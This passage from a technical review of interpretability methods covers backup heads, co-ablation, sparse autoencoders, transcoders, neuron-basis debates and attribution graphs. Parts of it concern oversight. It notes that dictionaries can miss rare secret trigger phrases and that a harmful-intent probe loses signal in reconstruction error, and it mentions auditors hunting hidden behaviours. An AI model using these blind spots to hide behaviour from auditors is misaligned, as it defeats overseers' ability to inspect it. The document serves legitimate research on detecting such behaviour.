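Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope γ, and straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at new strengths well. A part that switches on only after a failure would instead stay flat and then jump. Fifty-two of the 68 directions were counterweights, with a negative γ. They oppose the core in proportion to its signal, so weakening the core automatically weakens the opposition. With a strong enough change, featured counterweights in all four models began to support the original verdict. Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure would suggest, though the tasks and measures differ.

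If most repair works this way, the components behind it are easier to find than dormant backups, because a counterweight already lowers the score in the intact model. A sweep can detect it if the effect is large enough. In Gemma, one neuron contributed −2.1, compared with a total effect of 9.5 for the whole model. In Llama, the featured counterweight contributed only −0.10 out of 7.8, which a sweep could easily miss. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the strength of the coupling correlated with how closely the core's output weights matched the other part's input weights. A researcher who knows the core could use this correlation to shortlist candidates without running the model.

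However, weaker suppression doesn't seem to explain all of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from other components that contributed more to the answer, counted separately from those that suppressed it less. When twenty or more heads were ablated, these increased contributions accounted for at least twice as much repair as weaker suppression did.

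For finding circuits, the amount of repair matters more than its cause. If a head's direct effect is 2 and the model repairs 70% of it, ablation still shows an effect of 0.6, which may be enough to rank the head near the top. Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair therefore rarely changes which components look important, because a few have far larger effects than the rest. They make an exception for narrow tasks, where repair can be nearly complete. The name movers are one such case, and researchers usually search for circuits on narrow tasks.

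### Removing several components at once

The direct way to find redundancy is to remove components together, but testing pairs reveals only two-way redundancy. If any one of three paths is enough, removing two still leaves one that works. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads. The name movers and backups total eleven heads, and there are about nine quadrillion possible sets of that size. At 1,000 runs a second, testing them all on a single prompt would take nearly 300,000 years.

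Patching random subsets helps only a little. Suppose each subset includes every component with a probability of 3%, as in the check Kramár and colleagues use to bound what AtP\* missed. In the OR example, patching the first head matters only if the subset also contains the second, so the expected estimate is −0.03 instead of −1. Including half of all components in each subset would make it −0.5, but patching half the model would probably destroy the behaviour whichever components were included.

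Gong and colleagues avoid most of the combinations by assuming that the researcher already knows the main path. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), measures how much more each remaining component matters once the main path is gone:

growth(*n*) = size of *n*'s effect with the main path removed − size of *n*'s effect in the intact model

It takes 284 forward passes per prompt to measure how the effect of each of the other 141 heads changes when the three name movers are removed. The change in a component's effect provably combines its interactions with the removed heads, in pairs, triples and larger sets, so researchers don't have to test each combination.

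Gong and colleagues used each method to rank these heads and checked how high the eight known backups came. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance:

| What the ranking is based on | Score |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, intact model | 0.581 |
| Exact ablation of single heads, intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP, intact model | 0.650 |
| AtP\*, intact model | 0.665 |
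| Exact ablation of single heads, name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in the AtP\* estimate after removing the name movers | 0.938 |
| Growth in the exact effect after removing the name movers (CoAx) | 0.941 |

Exact ablation of the intact model was no better than the gradient estimates at finding the backup heads. Comparing the two states of the model did find them, and the gradient estimate was then almost as good as exact ablation. At least for these heads, the low scores came from testing only the intact model.

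Saturation and cancellation must be counted separately from redundancy, because in those cases the exact effect is substantial and only the gradient estimate is too small. An exact patch corrects the error. For a redundant pair or a dormant backup, an exact patch of one component still shows zero effect. A team that used its whole budget to replace estimates with exact single-component measurements would remove the errors from saturation and cancellation but keep all the errors from redundancy and dormant backups.

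The comparison with AtP\* suggests a way to search for backups among neurons with little compute, whereas exact co-ablation would take over 73,000 forward passes per prompt in GPT-2 small. However, Gong and colleagues tested it only on heads. The result also depends on removing the right heads first. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The method may therefore be of little use to a researcher who hasn't found the whole main path.

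Few other models have known backups to check CoAx against. Gong and colleagues used it to complete circuits in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, and the completed circuits did better than circuits with the same number of randomly added heads. This comparison shows that CoAx finds useful components in those models, but not how many backups it missed.

### Many small contributions

A distributed mechanism poses a different problem, because each component has a real effect of its own. Suppose five heads each carry 10% of a behaviour and 500 neurons each carry 0.1%, so that each group accounts for half. The top 20 components are then the five heads and 15 neurons, which together explain 51.5% of the behaviour. Explaining 90% would take 405 components.

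Every entry on the top-20 list is correct, but a reader would probably conclude from it that five heads produce the behaviour. If the contributions are independent, the reader can infer from the 48.5% missing from the sum of the effects that the list is incomplete, but not where the rest is.

Exact patching can measure the effect of each of these neurons, but small effects require many prompts. With a logit difference of 3.5, a contribution of 0.1% is 0.0035. If a neuron's effect typically varies by 0.05 from prompt to prompt, averaging over 100 prompts leaves an uncertainty of about 0.005, which is larger than the effect. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.001 requires 2,500 prompts, or 25 times as many runs.

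AtP has no special weakness with distributed mechanisms. Its linear estimate tends to be most accurate for small changes, and in Chen and colleagues' table, ADDER edges are the only ones that every method finds in both directions. Researchers usually lose distributed mechanisms later, when they keep only the top of the ranking. The gradient estimate may even help, because it takes little enough compute to average over thousands of prompts.

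Patching coarser components also helps, as long as opposing effects don't cancel. If the 500 neurons are all in one MLP layer, patching that layer shows the full 50% in a single run.

Whole layers can also share a task. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the John and Mary task when they switched off any one MLP layer other than the first, but could no longer do it when they switched off all the later MLP layers together. The experiment doesn't show whether these layers each add a small part, back each other up, or do some of both. A researcher could test this by removing the layers in progressively larger groups. The score would fall steadily if the layers contributed independently, but if they were backups it would stay high until the last one was removed.

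### Removing a circuit and searching again

If a model has a second route to the same answer, removing the first circuit and repeating the search should reveal it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) tried this in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B and found almost nothing.

The behaviour was the models' preference between nouns for people and nouns for things as the next word. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by something like a storm. The score was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of several hundred nouns for things. Punzo and colleagues ranked the edges with EAP-IG and took the smallest circuit they tested that had a faithfulness of at least 85%. It contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and 7%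 to 13% in the other models, so the mechanism was fairly spread out.

They then removed the circuit and ran EAP-IG again on what remained. The best new circuit in any of the four models had a faithfulness of about 0.0004, where 1 would match the full model. Even when they removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best new circuits reached 0.016 to 0.056, but removing other groups of 20 high-ranked edges always left a faithfulness of at least 0.58.

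EAP-IG can overlook dormant backups, but that probably doesn't explain this result. With only the top 20 edges removed, the rest of the model, run as a whole, had a faithfulness of 0.014 to 0.056. Any backup in the remaining edges could have taken effect, even if a search would have missed it. This is good evidence that these models have no independent second route for this task, at least under this kind of removal.

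Punzo and colleagues note that the test doesn't rule out every form of distributed redundancy. A backup might appear only with different prompts or a different score, or it might need a much larger set of edges. The kind of removal also matters, because they replaced the removed signals with corrupted ones, which favour the opposite answer. A backup that acts only when no other component has produced an answer might therefore have stayed inactive.

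The 20 edges may also be a bottleneck that every route shares. In all four models, one of the highest-scoring edges connects the input to the first MLP layer, which prepares information about the verb for later layers. Cutting that edge could disable both a main path and its backup. The John and Mary circuit has the same arrangement on a smaller scale. Chen and colleagues found that its S-inhibition heads feed the backup name movers as well as the main ones. Removing the S-inhibition heads along with the name movers would probably make GPT-2 small appear to have no backups, although it has at least eight.

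## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders: training cost and what they leave out

When 500 neurons each contribute 0.1% of a behaviour, a search over individual neurons finds only small, separate effects. But if those neurons regularly act together, a single direction in the layer's output may capture their joint contribution. Sparse dictionaries are meant to find such directions so that researchers can patch the whole group as one component. However, researchers must first train the dictionary, and the training objective favours some patterns over others.

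### How a dictionary rewrites an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that takes an activation *x* and reproduces it from a few features. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe an encoder and a decoder, which in simplified notation are

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of trained weights, and *b* and *c* are trained constants. The list *f* has one entry per feature and is usually much longer than *x*, but the function σ sets nearly all of its entries to zero. In the JumpReLU version, σ zeroes every entry below that feature's learned threshold. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps only the *k* largest entries. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction *x̂* is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's entry in *f*.

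Training a JumpReLU autoencoder minimises

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The squared difference penalises a poor copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on active features. The autoencoder trains without concept labels, so researchers work out what a feature stands for afterwards, from the texts that activate it.

A transcoder has the same form but imitates a computation. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output:

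loss = ‖MLP(*x*) − *ŷ*‖² + λ × (number of active features)

A transcoder's features can stand in for the layer's neurons. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gemma Scope 2* that the direct connection between two transcoder features becomes linear if the researcher freezes the attention patterns. A linear estimate of that connection then has no error from curvature. This makes transcoders suitable for attribution graphs, which trace one prompt's computation from feature to feature.

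### A large cost, paid once

Patching needs no preparation, but it must be run again for each new behaviour. Most of the compute for a dictionary goes into training, which developers do only once. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models, contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Google DeepMind trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

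Training one dictionary takes relatively little compute. Lieberum and colleagues report that a dictionary of 131,000 features takes 45 milliseconds per batch on eight TPUv3 chips, so training on 8 billion tokens in batches of 4,096 activations takes about a day. But the model has to produce the activations first, and storing them takes about 100 tebibytes for one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The project saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, because storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as generating them again. Training all the project's dictionaries took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the total at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

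Patching every neuron of Gemma 2 9B at every position, for 100 prompt pairs of 15 tokens, takes about 900 million forward passes. At two operations per parameter for each token, that is roughly 2.4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Training Gemma Scope took about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, or about 6 × 10²² operations, which is enough for some 250 of these sweeps. The suite would save compute overall if enough researchers were otherwise going to run such sweeps, but AtP estimates the same effects with the compute of about four forward passes per pair. Gemma Scope's training compute would cover more than 500 million AtP analyses of this size. Saving compute is therefore a poor reason to train a dictionary. The argument for training one is that its features are easier to understand than neurons, or that they bring together mechanisms that are split across neurons.

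Once the dictionary is trained, analysis takes little compute because few features are active at a time. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 602,000 neurons to patch at one token. With one dictionary per layer and 50 active features in each, about 2,100 features are active at that token on the clean prompt, and at most another 2,100 on the corrupted one. Features that are inactive on both prompts have no difference to patch, so testing the rest takes at most 4,200 runs. This shortcut also skips backup features that are inactive on both prompts, but ordinary patching would have scored them at zero anyway.

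Labelling features adds to the cost. An early comparison, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, covered only 40 to 150 features per dictionary because its automatic procedure was expensive. McDougall and colleagues have a language model write an explanation of a feature from example texts, then test whether the explanation predicts which other texts activate the feature. A good average score can still mislead because, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues note, averaging over randomly chosen features gives little weight to an uninterpretable feature that is active on a large share of tokens. A convincing label also doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

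Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters to produce it. Llama Scope, a smaller suite for Llama 3.1 8B, has two dictionary sizes per layer and 50 active features per token (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*). AI companies also train dictionaries on their proprietary models, but Lieberum and colleagues note that outside researchers struggle to build on that work.

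Public suites cover fewer layers or models where training takes the most compute. The dictionaries released in 2024 for Gemma 2 27B cover only three of its 46 layers. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of its models, but it includes million-feature dictionaries for only four layers of each. It includes cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers at once, for only the two smallest models. The parameter count of such a transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, which presumably explains the limit.

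Users also have to choose a dictionary size. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries with 262,000 features for most searches for behavioural traits, but suggests that people tracing circuits may want the 16,000-feature ones, because circuit analysis can require a very large amount of compute. Circuit researchers who follow this advice will miss any features that only the wider dictionary contains.

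### Mechanisms that drop out of the dictionary

The penalty λ on each active feature works against mechanisms with many weak parts. In the simple case where the active directions are orthogonal, using a feature of strength *a* lowers the squared error by *a*² and adds a penalty of λ, so it lowers the total loss only if *a*² is larger than λ.

Suppose the penalty λ for each active feature is 0.04 and a mechanism consists of 500 parts of strength 0.1. Representing one part would reduce the error by 0.01 but add 0.04 in penalty, so the best dictionary represents none of them. All 500 together would reduce the error by 5, as much as a single feature of strength 2.24, which would add only 0.04 in penalty. If the parts always occur together, the dictionary can learn their sum as one feature, and dictionaries help most in this case. If the parts occur in changing combinations, they end up in the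 reconstruction error, where a search over features cannot find them.

Engels and colleagues studied this error, which they call dark matter, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the original activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the layer and the dictionary. Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. In middle layers of two Gemma models, the part of the error that a linear function could not predict stayed roughly constant when dictionaries grew from 16,000 to a million features with the number of active features fixed.

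Engels and colleagues call this part nonlinear error. New autoencoders trained on it gave worse reconstructions and less interpretable features than those trained on the rest of the error, so it probably contains fewer ordinary features that a bigger dictionary would eventually learn. When they inserted reconstructions into the model, nonlinear error raised prediction loss roughly in proportion to the size of the error. Better optimisation of the feature strengths reduced nonlinear error only slightly, while information from dictionaries in earlier layers reduced it more.

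A researcher can patch the whole reconstruction error as one component, like a whole layer. This shows how much of a behaviour depends on the error, but not how the error contributes to it.

Dictionaries also miss rare concepts. Engels and colleagues cite tests on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, in which a concept's frequency predicted whether a dictionary had a feature for it. Training minimizes the average loss with a fixed number of features, and a feature for a rare concept reduces that average very little because it is active on few tokens. In 8 billion tokens of training text, a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens appears about 80 times, and a secret trigger phrase may not appear at all. McDougall and colleagues say that dictionaries completely miss some features that wider ones capture, and they list measuring how much is missing as an open problem.

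The training of Gemma Scope 2 also excludes some very common features. McDougall and colleagues penalized features that are active too often, partly because frequent features tend to be harder to interpret. An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every feature that was active on more than 10% of tokens. If a model has a mechanism that runs on half of all tokens, a dictionary trained with that version has to split the mechanism among rarer features or leave it in the reconstruction error.

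### Mechanisms that come apart

A wider dictionary can also cause feature splitting, in which several features represent a concept that a narrower dictionary represents with one. Suppose a "legal text" feature accounts for 10% of a behaviour, and a wider dictionary replaces it with 20 features for different areas of law. On any one prompt, the matching feature still accounts for 10%. Averaged over prompts spread evenly across all 20 areas, each feature accounts for only 0.5% and may fall below the cut-off. Averaging over many prompts, which is otherwise good practice, therefore makes researchers more likely to miss the concept.

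In feature absorption, a problem that Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose a dictionary has features for "city" and "Paris". Activating both on the word "Paris" incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If training adds the "city" direction to the "Paris" feature, that feature alone can represent both, and the penalty falls to λ. The "city" feature then stays inactive on "Paris" but still activates on most other cities.

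If a "Paris" feature has absorbed the "city" feature, patching "city" on a prompt about Paris shows no effect, even if the model is using the fact that Paris is a city. The dictionary still contains that information, but in the "Paris" feature. A researcher comparing prompts about many cities would see a different feature each time and could conclude that the model has a separate mechanism for each city. Gemma Scope 2 uses the Matryoshka loss, a training method that reduces absorption.

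Standard dictionaries also split concepts by layer, because each dictionary covers one place in one layer, while a model may build up or carry a concept over many layers. When McDougall and colleagues tried to assemble a multi-layer dictionary from single-layer ones, they kept selecting features from different layers with nearly the same meaning. A mechanism that spans 40 layers can therefore appear as 40 features. Cross-layer transcoders combine some of these features. On a test prompt in Gemma 3 1B, they needed fewer features than single-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on the output.

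All these dictionaries assume that a concept is a direction and that a feature's strength measures how much of the concept is present. Engels and colleagues cite evidence that Mistral and Llama models represent some concepts on a circle instead. If a model placed the twelve months on a circle and added months by moving around it, a dictionary might learn twelve separate features, and a list of them would not show the rotation. Structures that fit no set of directions, such as the "onion-like" representations that other researchers found in small recurrent networks, could end up in the dictionary's error.

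Many different dictionaries can reach nearly the same loss, so the random seed affects which one training produces. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from different seeds learn different features. A second dictionary may only divide the same mechanism differently, or it may have a feature for something the first missed and left in its reconstruction error. If a feature appeared in half of all training runs, a researcher using one dictionary would have an even chance of missing it. Using three independently trained dictionaries would reduce that chance to one in eight but take three times as much training compute. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeated seeds for only one combination of width and sparsity in some of its groups.

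### A test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features helped with the practical task of detecting prompts written with harmful intent. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts. A separate set of 3,850 prompts contained new kinds of requests and new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals).

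The standard method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the full activation. Smith and colleagues expected a classifier restricted to a few features to transfer better to the new prompts, since it had less room to pick up accidental patterns. The opposite happened:

| What the classifier could use | Result |
|---|---|
| The full activation | Nearly perfect, also on the new prompts |
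| One feature | Could not even fit the training prompts |
| About 20 features | Good on familiar kinds of prompt, clearly worse on the new ones |
| The dictionary's full reconstruction | Clearly worse than the full activation on the new prompts |

The reconstruction result matters most for localization because that classifier could use every active feature and still did worse, so the dictionary had discarded information about harmful intent. More training on chat data closed only about half the gap between the sparse classifiers and the linear probe. A researcher searching the features for harmful intent would have found pieces of it but missed some of the signal, which was in the reconstruction error.

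Smith and colleagues note that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combined many concepts and the dictionary was working as intended. Even if so, the dictionary lacked the unit they needed. Because of this result and other groups' negative results on steering and on making models forget knowledge, they gave lower priority to basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field had overinvested in them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that by December 2025 the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering in general.

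*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists earlier, more encouraging studies in which features helped remove bias from a classifier, revealed misaligned features in a preference model and stopped a model from writing regular expressions. But each study covered a single example, and not all rigorously compared their results with simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that classifiers built on features do not consistently beat simpler ones in difficult conditions, and that better reconstruction may not make a dictionary more useful.

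The best defence of dictionaries is that probing is the wrong test. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find what somebody already suspects, whereas a dictionary can reveal something nobody thought to label. For example, Smith and colleagues used features to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before the main test, which also helped the linear probe. They still expect dictionaries to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

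Researchers at Anthropic use SAEs to characterise safety-relevant behaviour, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call them a valuable tool for this in *Circuits Updates*. The researchers start from a transcript in which a model did something worrying and look for active features, such as features for distress or awareness of being tested. But even short transcripts produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many concern syntax or particular words.

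Der and colleagues averaged the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and trained a dictionary on the averages. If 50 features are active at a time, a 1,000-token reply gives 50 features to read instead of 50,000 activations, 50 for each token. In one example, a model wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary per-token features were mostly about numbers, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. When a language model compared the two sets as complete descriptions of a turn, it chose the averaged features 77% of the time. But when the features were used to pick the right turn out of ten, the averaged ones succeeded only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary ones. Averaging reduces the amount to read and brings out what lasts through the whole reply, but it loses details that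 appear at only a few tokens.

Anthropic's team has also since shifted its focus from fully decomposing models into components to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026).

### Do neurons need a dictionary?

Researchers turned to dictionary learning because of polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. But *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways a neuron can become polysemantic, for example when concepts have separate directions that don't line up with the neurons.

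*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the original evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. The classic case was InceptionV1, an image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements but the same size and data, and reports that 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of many specific kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

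Cammarata gives preliminary figures for a language model, Qwen3-32B. Each neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and about 90% of these directions had one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The difference comes partly from better tools and partly from what counts as one function. For example, one neuron began with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as one concept that grew, where earlier researchers might have seen unrelated inputs. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes.

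In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell texts that activated it from random texts with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

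In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic fellows project, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, although it seems to mix unrelated topics if judged only by its inputs. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

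These results depend partly on the J-lens, a tool for reading out the concepts represented in a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates* that noisy gradients from some token positions corrupt its readings, and they built an improved version. However, Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off, so they did not rely on readings alone. They report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons also help auditors find hidden behaviours.

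If neurons are interpretable, researchers don't have to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or transcoder, and they avoid its reconstruction error and dependence on random seeds. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. But a small circuit for one behaviour doesn't mean that a model needs few neurons overall.

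inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured this in 23 open models, fixing the allowed rise in loss at the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A Gemma Scope 2 transcoder suite with 100 active features in each of the largest model's 62 layers would have 6,200 active features per token. The comparison is rough, because the transcoders may raise the loss by more than 2.9%. Still, a researcher who skips the dictionary may have dozens of times as many components to search.

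inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure leaves out the model's shared expert, an MLP block that processes every token. With that block included, Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, though a better ranking would need only 12%. Another objection concerns the texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks whether the descriptions would hold up on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. An auditor would care most about inputs like these.

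In the neuron results, distributed mechanisms are still spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. A researcher who finds one of them can therefore guess what it contributes, but still has to find the others. These results also cover only neurons in MLP layers, so they don't replace the dictionaries that researchers train on attention outputs.

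## Tracing circuits through dictionary features

A list of active features shows which concepts a model is using on a prompt, but not how one leads to the next. To describe a mechanism, researchers also have to measure the connections between features, and even a short prompt can have millions of them. Gradients reduce the compute enough to make this practical. The main methods for tracing feature circuits therefore approximate twice, first by replacing the real activations with a dictionary's approximation of them, and then by using a linear estimate instead of exact patching.

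### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Because the autoencoders' copies are imperfect, they write each activation as

activation = sum of active features + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error. It accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Every feature at every token position is a node in the graph, and so is every ε, so the nodes together still add up to the real model. Marks and colleagues estimate each node's effect with attribution patching or integrated gradients, discard the nodes below a threshold, and then do the same for edges.

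This method can miss part of a mechanism in two ways. The dictionary may have no feature for that part, which leaves it in the error term ε, or the gradient estimate may score an existing feature too low. Exact patching can correct only the second error.

Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there. Its compute grows with the number of points where gradients are evaluated and with the depth of the model, since nodes that feed into one another need separate passes. Marks and colleagues could use it because their models were small.

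Marks and colleagues tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement, using sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the model's performance, while a circuit of single neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to reproduce half. Counting nodes favours the feature circuits, because one error node can contain many unexplained directions. When the researchers removed the error nodes of the residual stream, the circuits' performance dropped severely, so some of their faithfulness came from nodes that nobody can interpret.

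Researchers had to label nodes by hand, which limited the circuits further. For a detailed case study, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes were left. The resulting circuit showed a readable algorithm, in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry that information past the end of the clause. But its faithfulness was 0.21, meaning it reproduced only about a fifth of the behaviour.

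An incomplete circuit can still be useful. In another experiment, a classifier had to identify people's professions after training on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person read through the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that concerned gender. Accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5% on balanced data, and the share of the classifier's answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%.

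### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Connections between transcoder features are easier to trace than those between autoencoder features, because transcoders replace the nonlinear functions of the MLP layers. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), researchers trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to study circuits in GPT-2 small, including the one that completes a range of years. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the approach, developing their method on an 18-layer research model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

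The result is an attribution graph, which describes how the model arrived at one output token on one prompt. Building it takes six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
2. Put its features in place of the model's MLP neurons, which gives a replacement model.
3. For the chosen prompt, freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model, and add the reconstruction errors back in.
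4. Compute the linear contribution of every active feature to every later one.
5. Prune the graph, then label the remaining features and group similar ones.
6. Change groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 H100 GPU-hours for a transcoder with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 for one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B. The larger transcoder takes about as much compute as three or four Edge Pruning runs on CodeLlama-13B, but it can be reused to study any behaviour of its model.

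Even a large transcoder is an imperfect substitute. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the replacement model that used it had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. This test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

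Step 3 adds the errors back, so every activation and output matches the original exactly for one prompt. But the match comes from constants that the researchers copied from the original run, so it isn't evidence that the features do what the MLP layers did.

### Computing and pruning the edges

Once the attention patterns and normalisation factors are constants, a feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier activations. Each edge is one term of that sum:

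edge from *s* to *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

The weight sums every route from the source feature *s* to the target feature *t* through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, excluding routes through other features. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, the edge is 2. If the total input to "say Austin" is 5, "Texas" supplies 40% of it. Saturation cannot distort an edge because these routes are linear, but the choice of what to freeze is now where the approximation lies.

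One backward pass from a feature gives all its incoming edges. Haiku's transcoder has about 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt has around 4,700, and its full graph takes roughly as many backward passes. This is about twice the compute of patching each feature once, but the graph covers around 11 million possible pairs of features, whereas patching would give only each feature's effect on the output. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start at the output and expand only the most influential nodes, so the search never reaches some of the weaker ones.

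Nobody can read millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values, scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix *A*. They then add up the paths of every length:

influence = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

Researchers keep enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the total influence on the output. Influence is calculated from absolute values, so paths with opposite effects don't cancel at this stage. Opposite effects can still cancel earlier, within an edge that sums several attention heads.

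For one prompt, which asked the model to complete an acronym, the cut-off had this effect:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes. Increasing the graph from 55 nodes to 236 raises the score by only 0.17, so many of the added nodes each contribute little.

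A cut-off based on total influence preserves distributed mechanisms better than a fixed top 20 would. With five features at 10% of the influence each and 500 at 0.1% each, as in the earlier example, the default would keep the five and 300 of the others. But if a mechanism consisted of 200 weak features that together supplied 20% of the influence, and every other feature was stronger, pruning would delete the whole mechanism.

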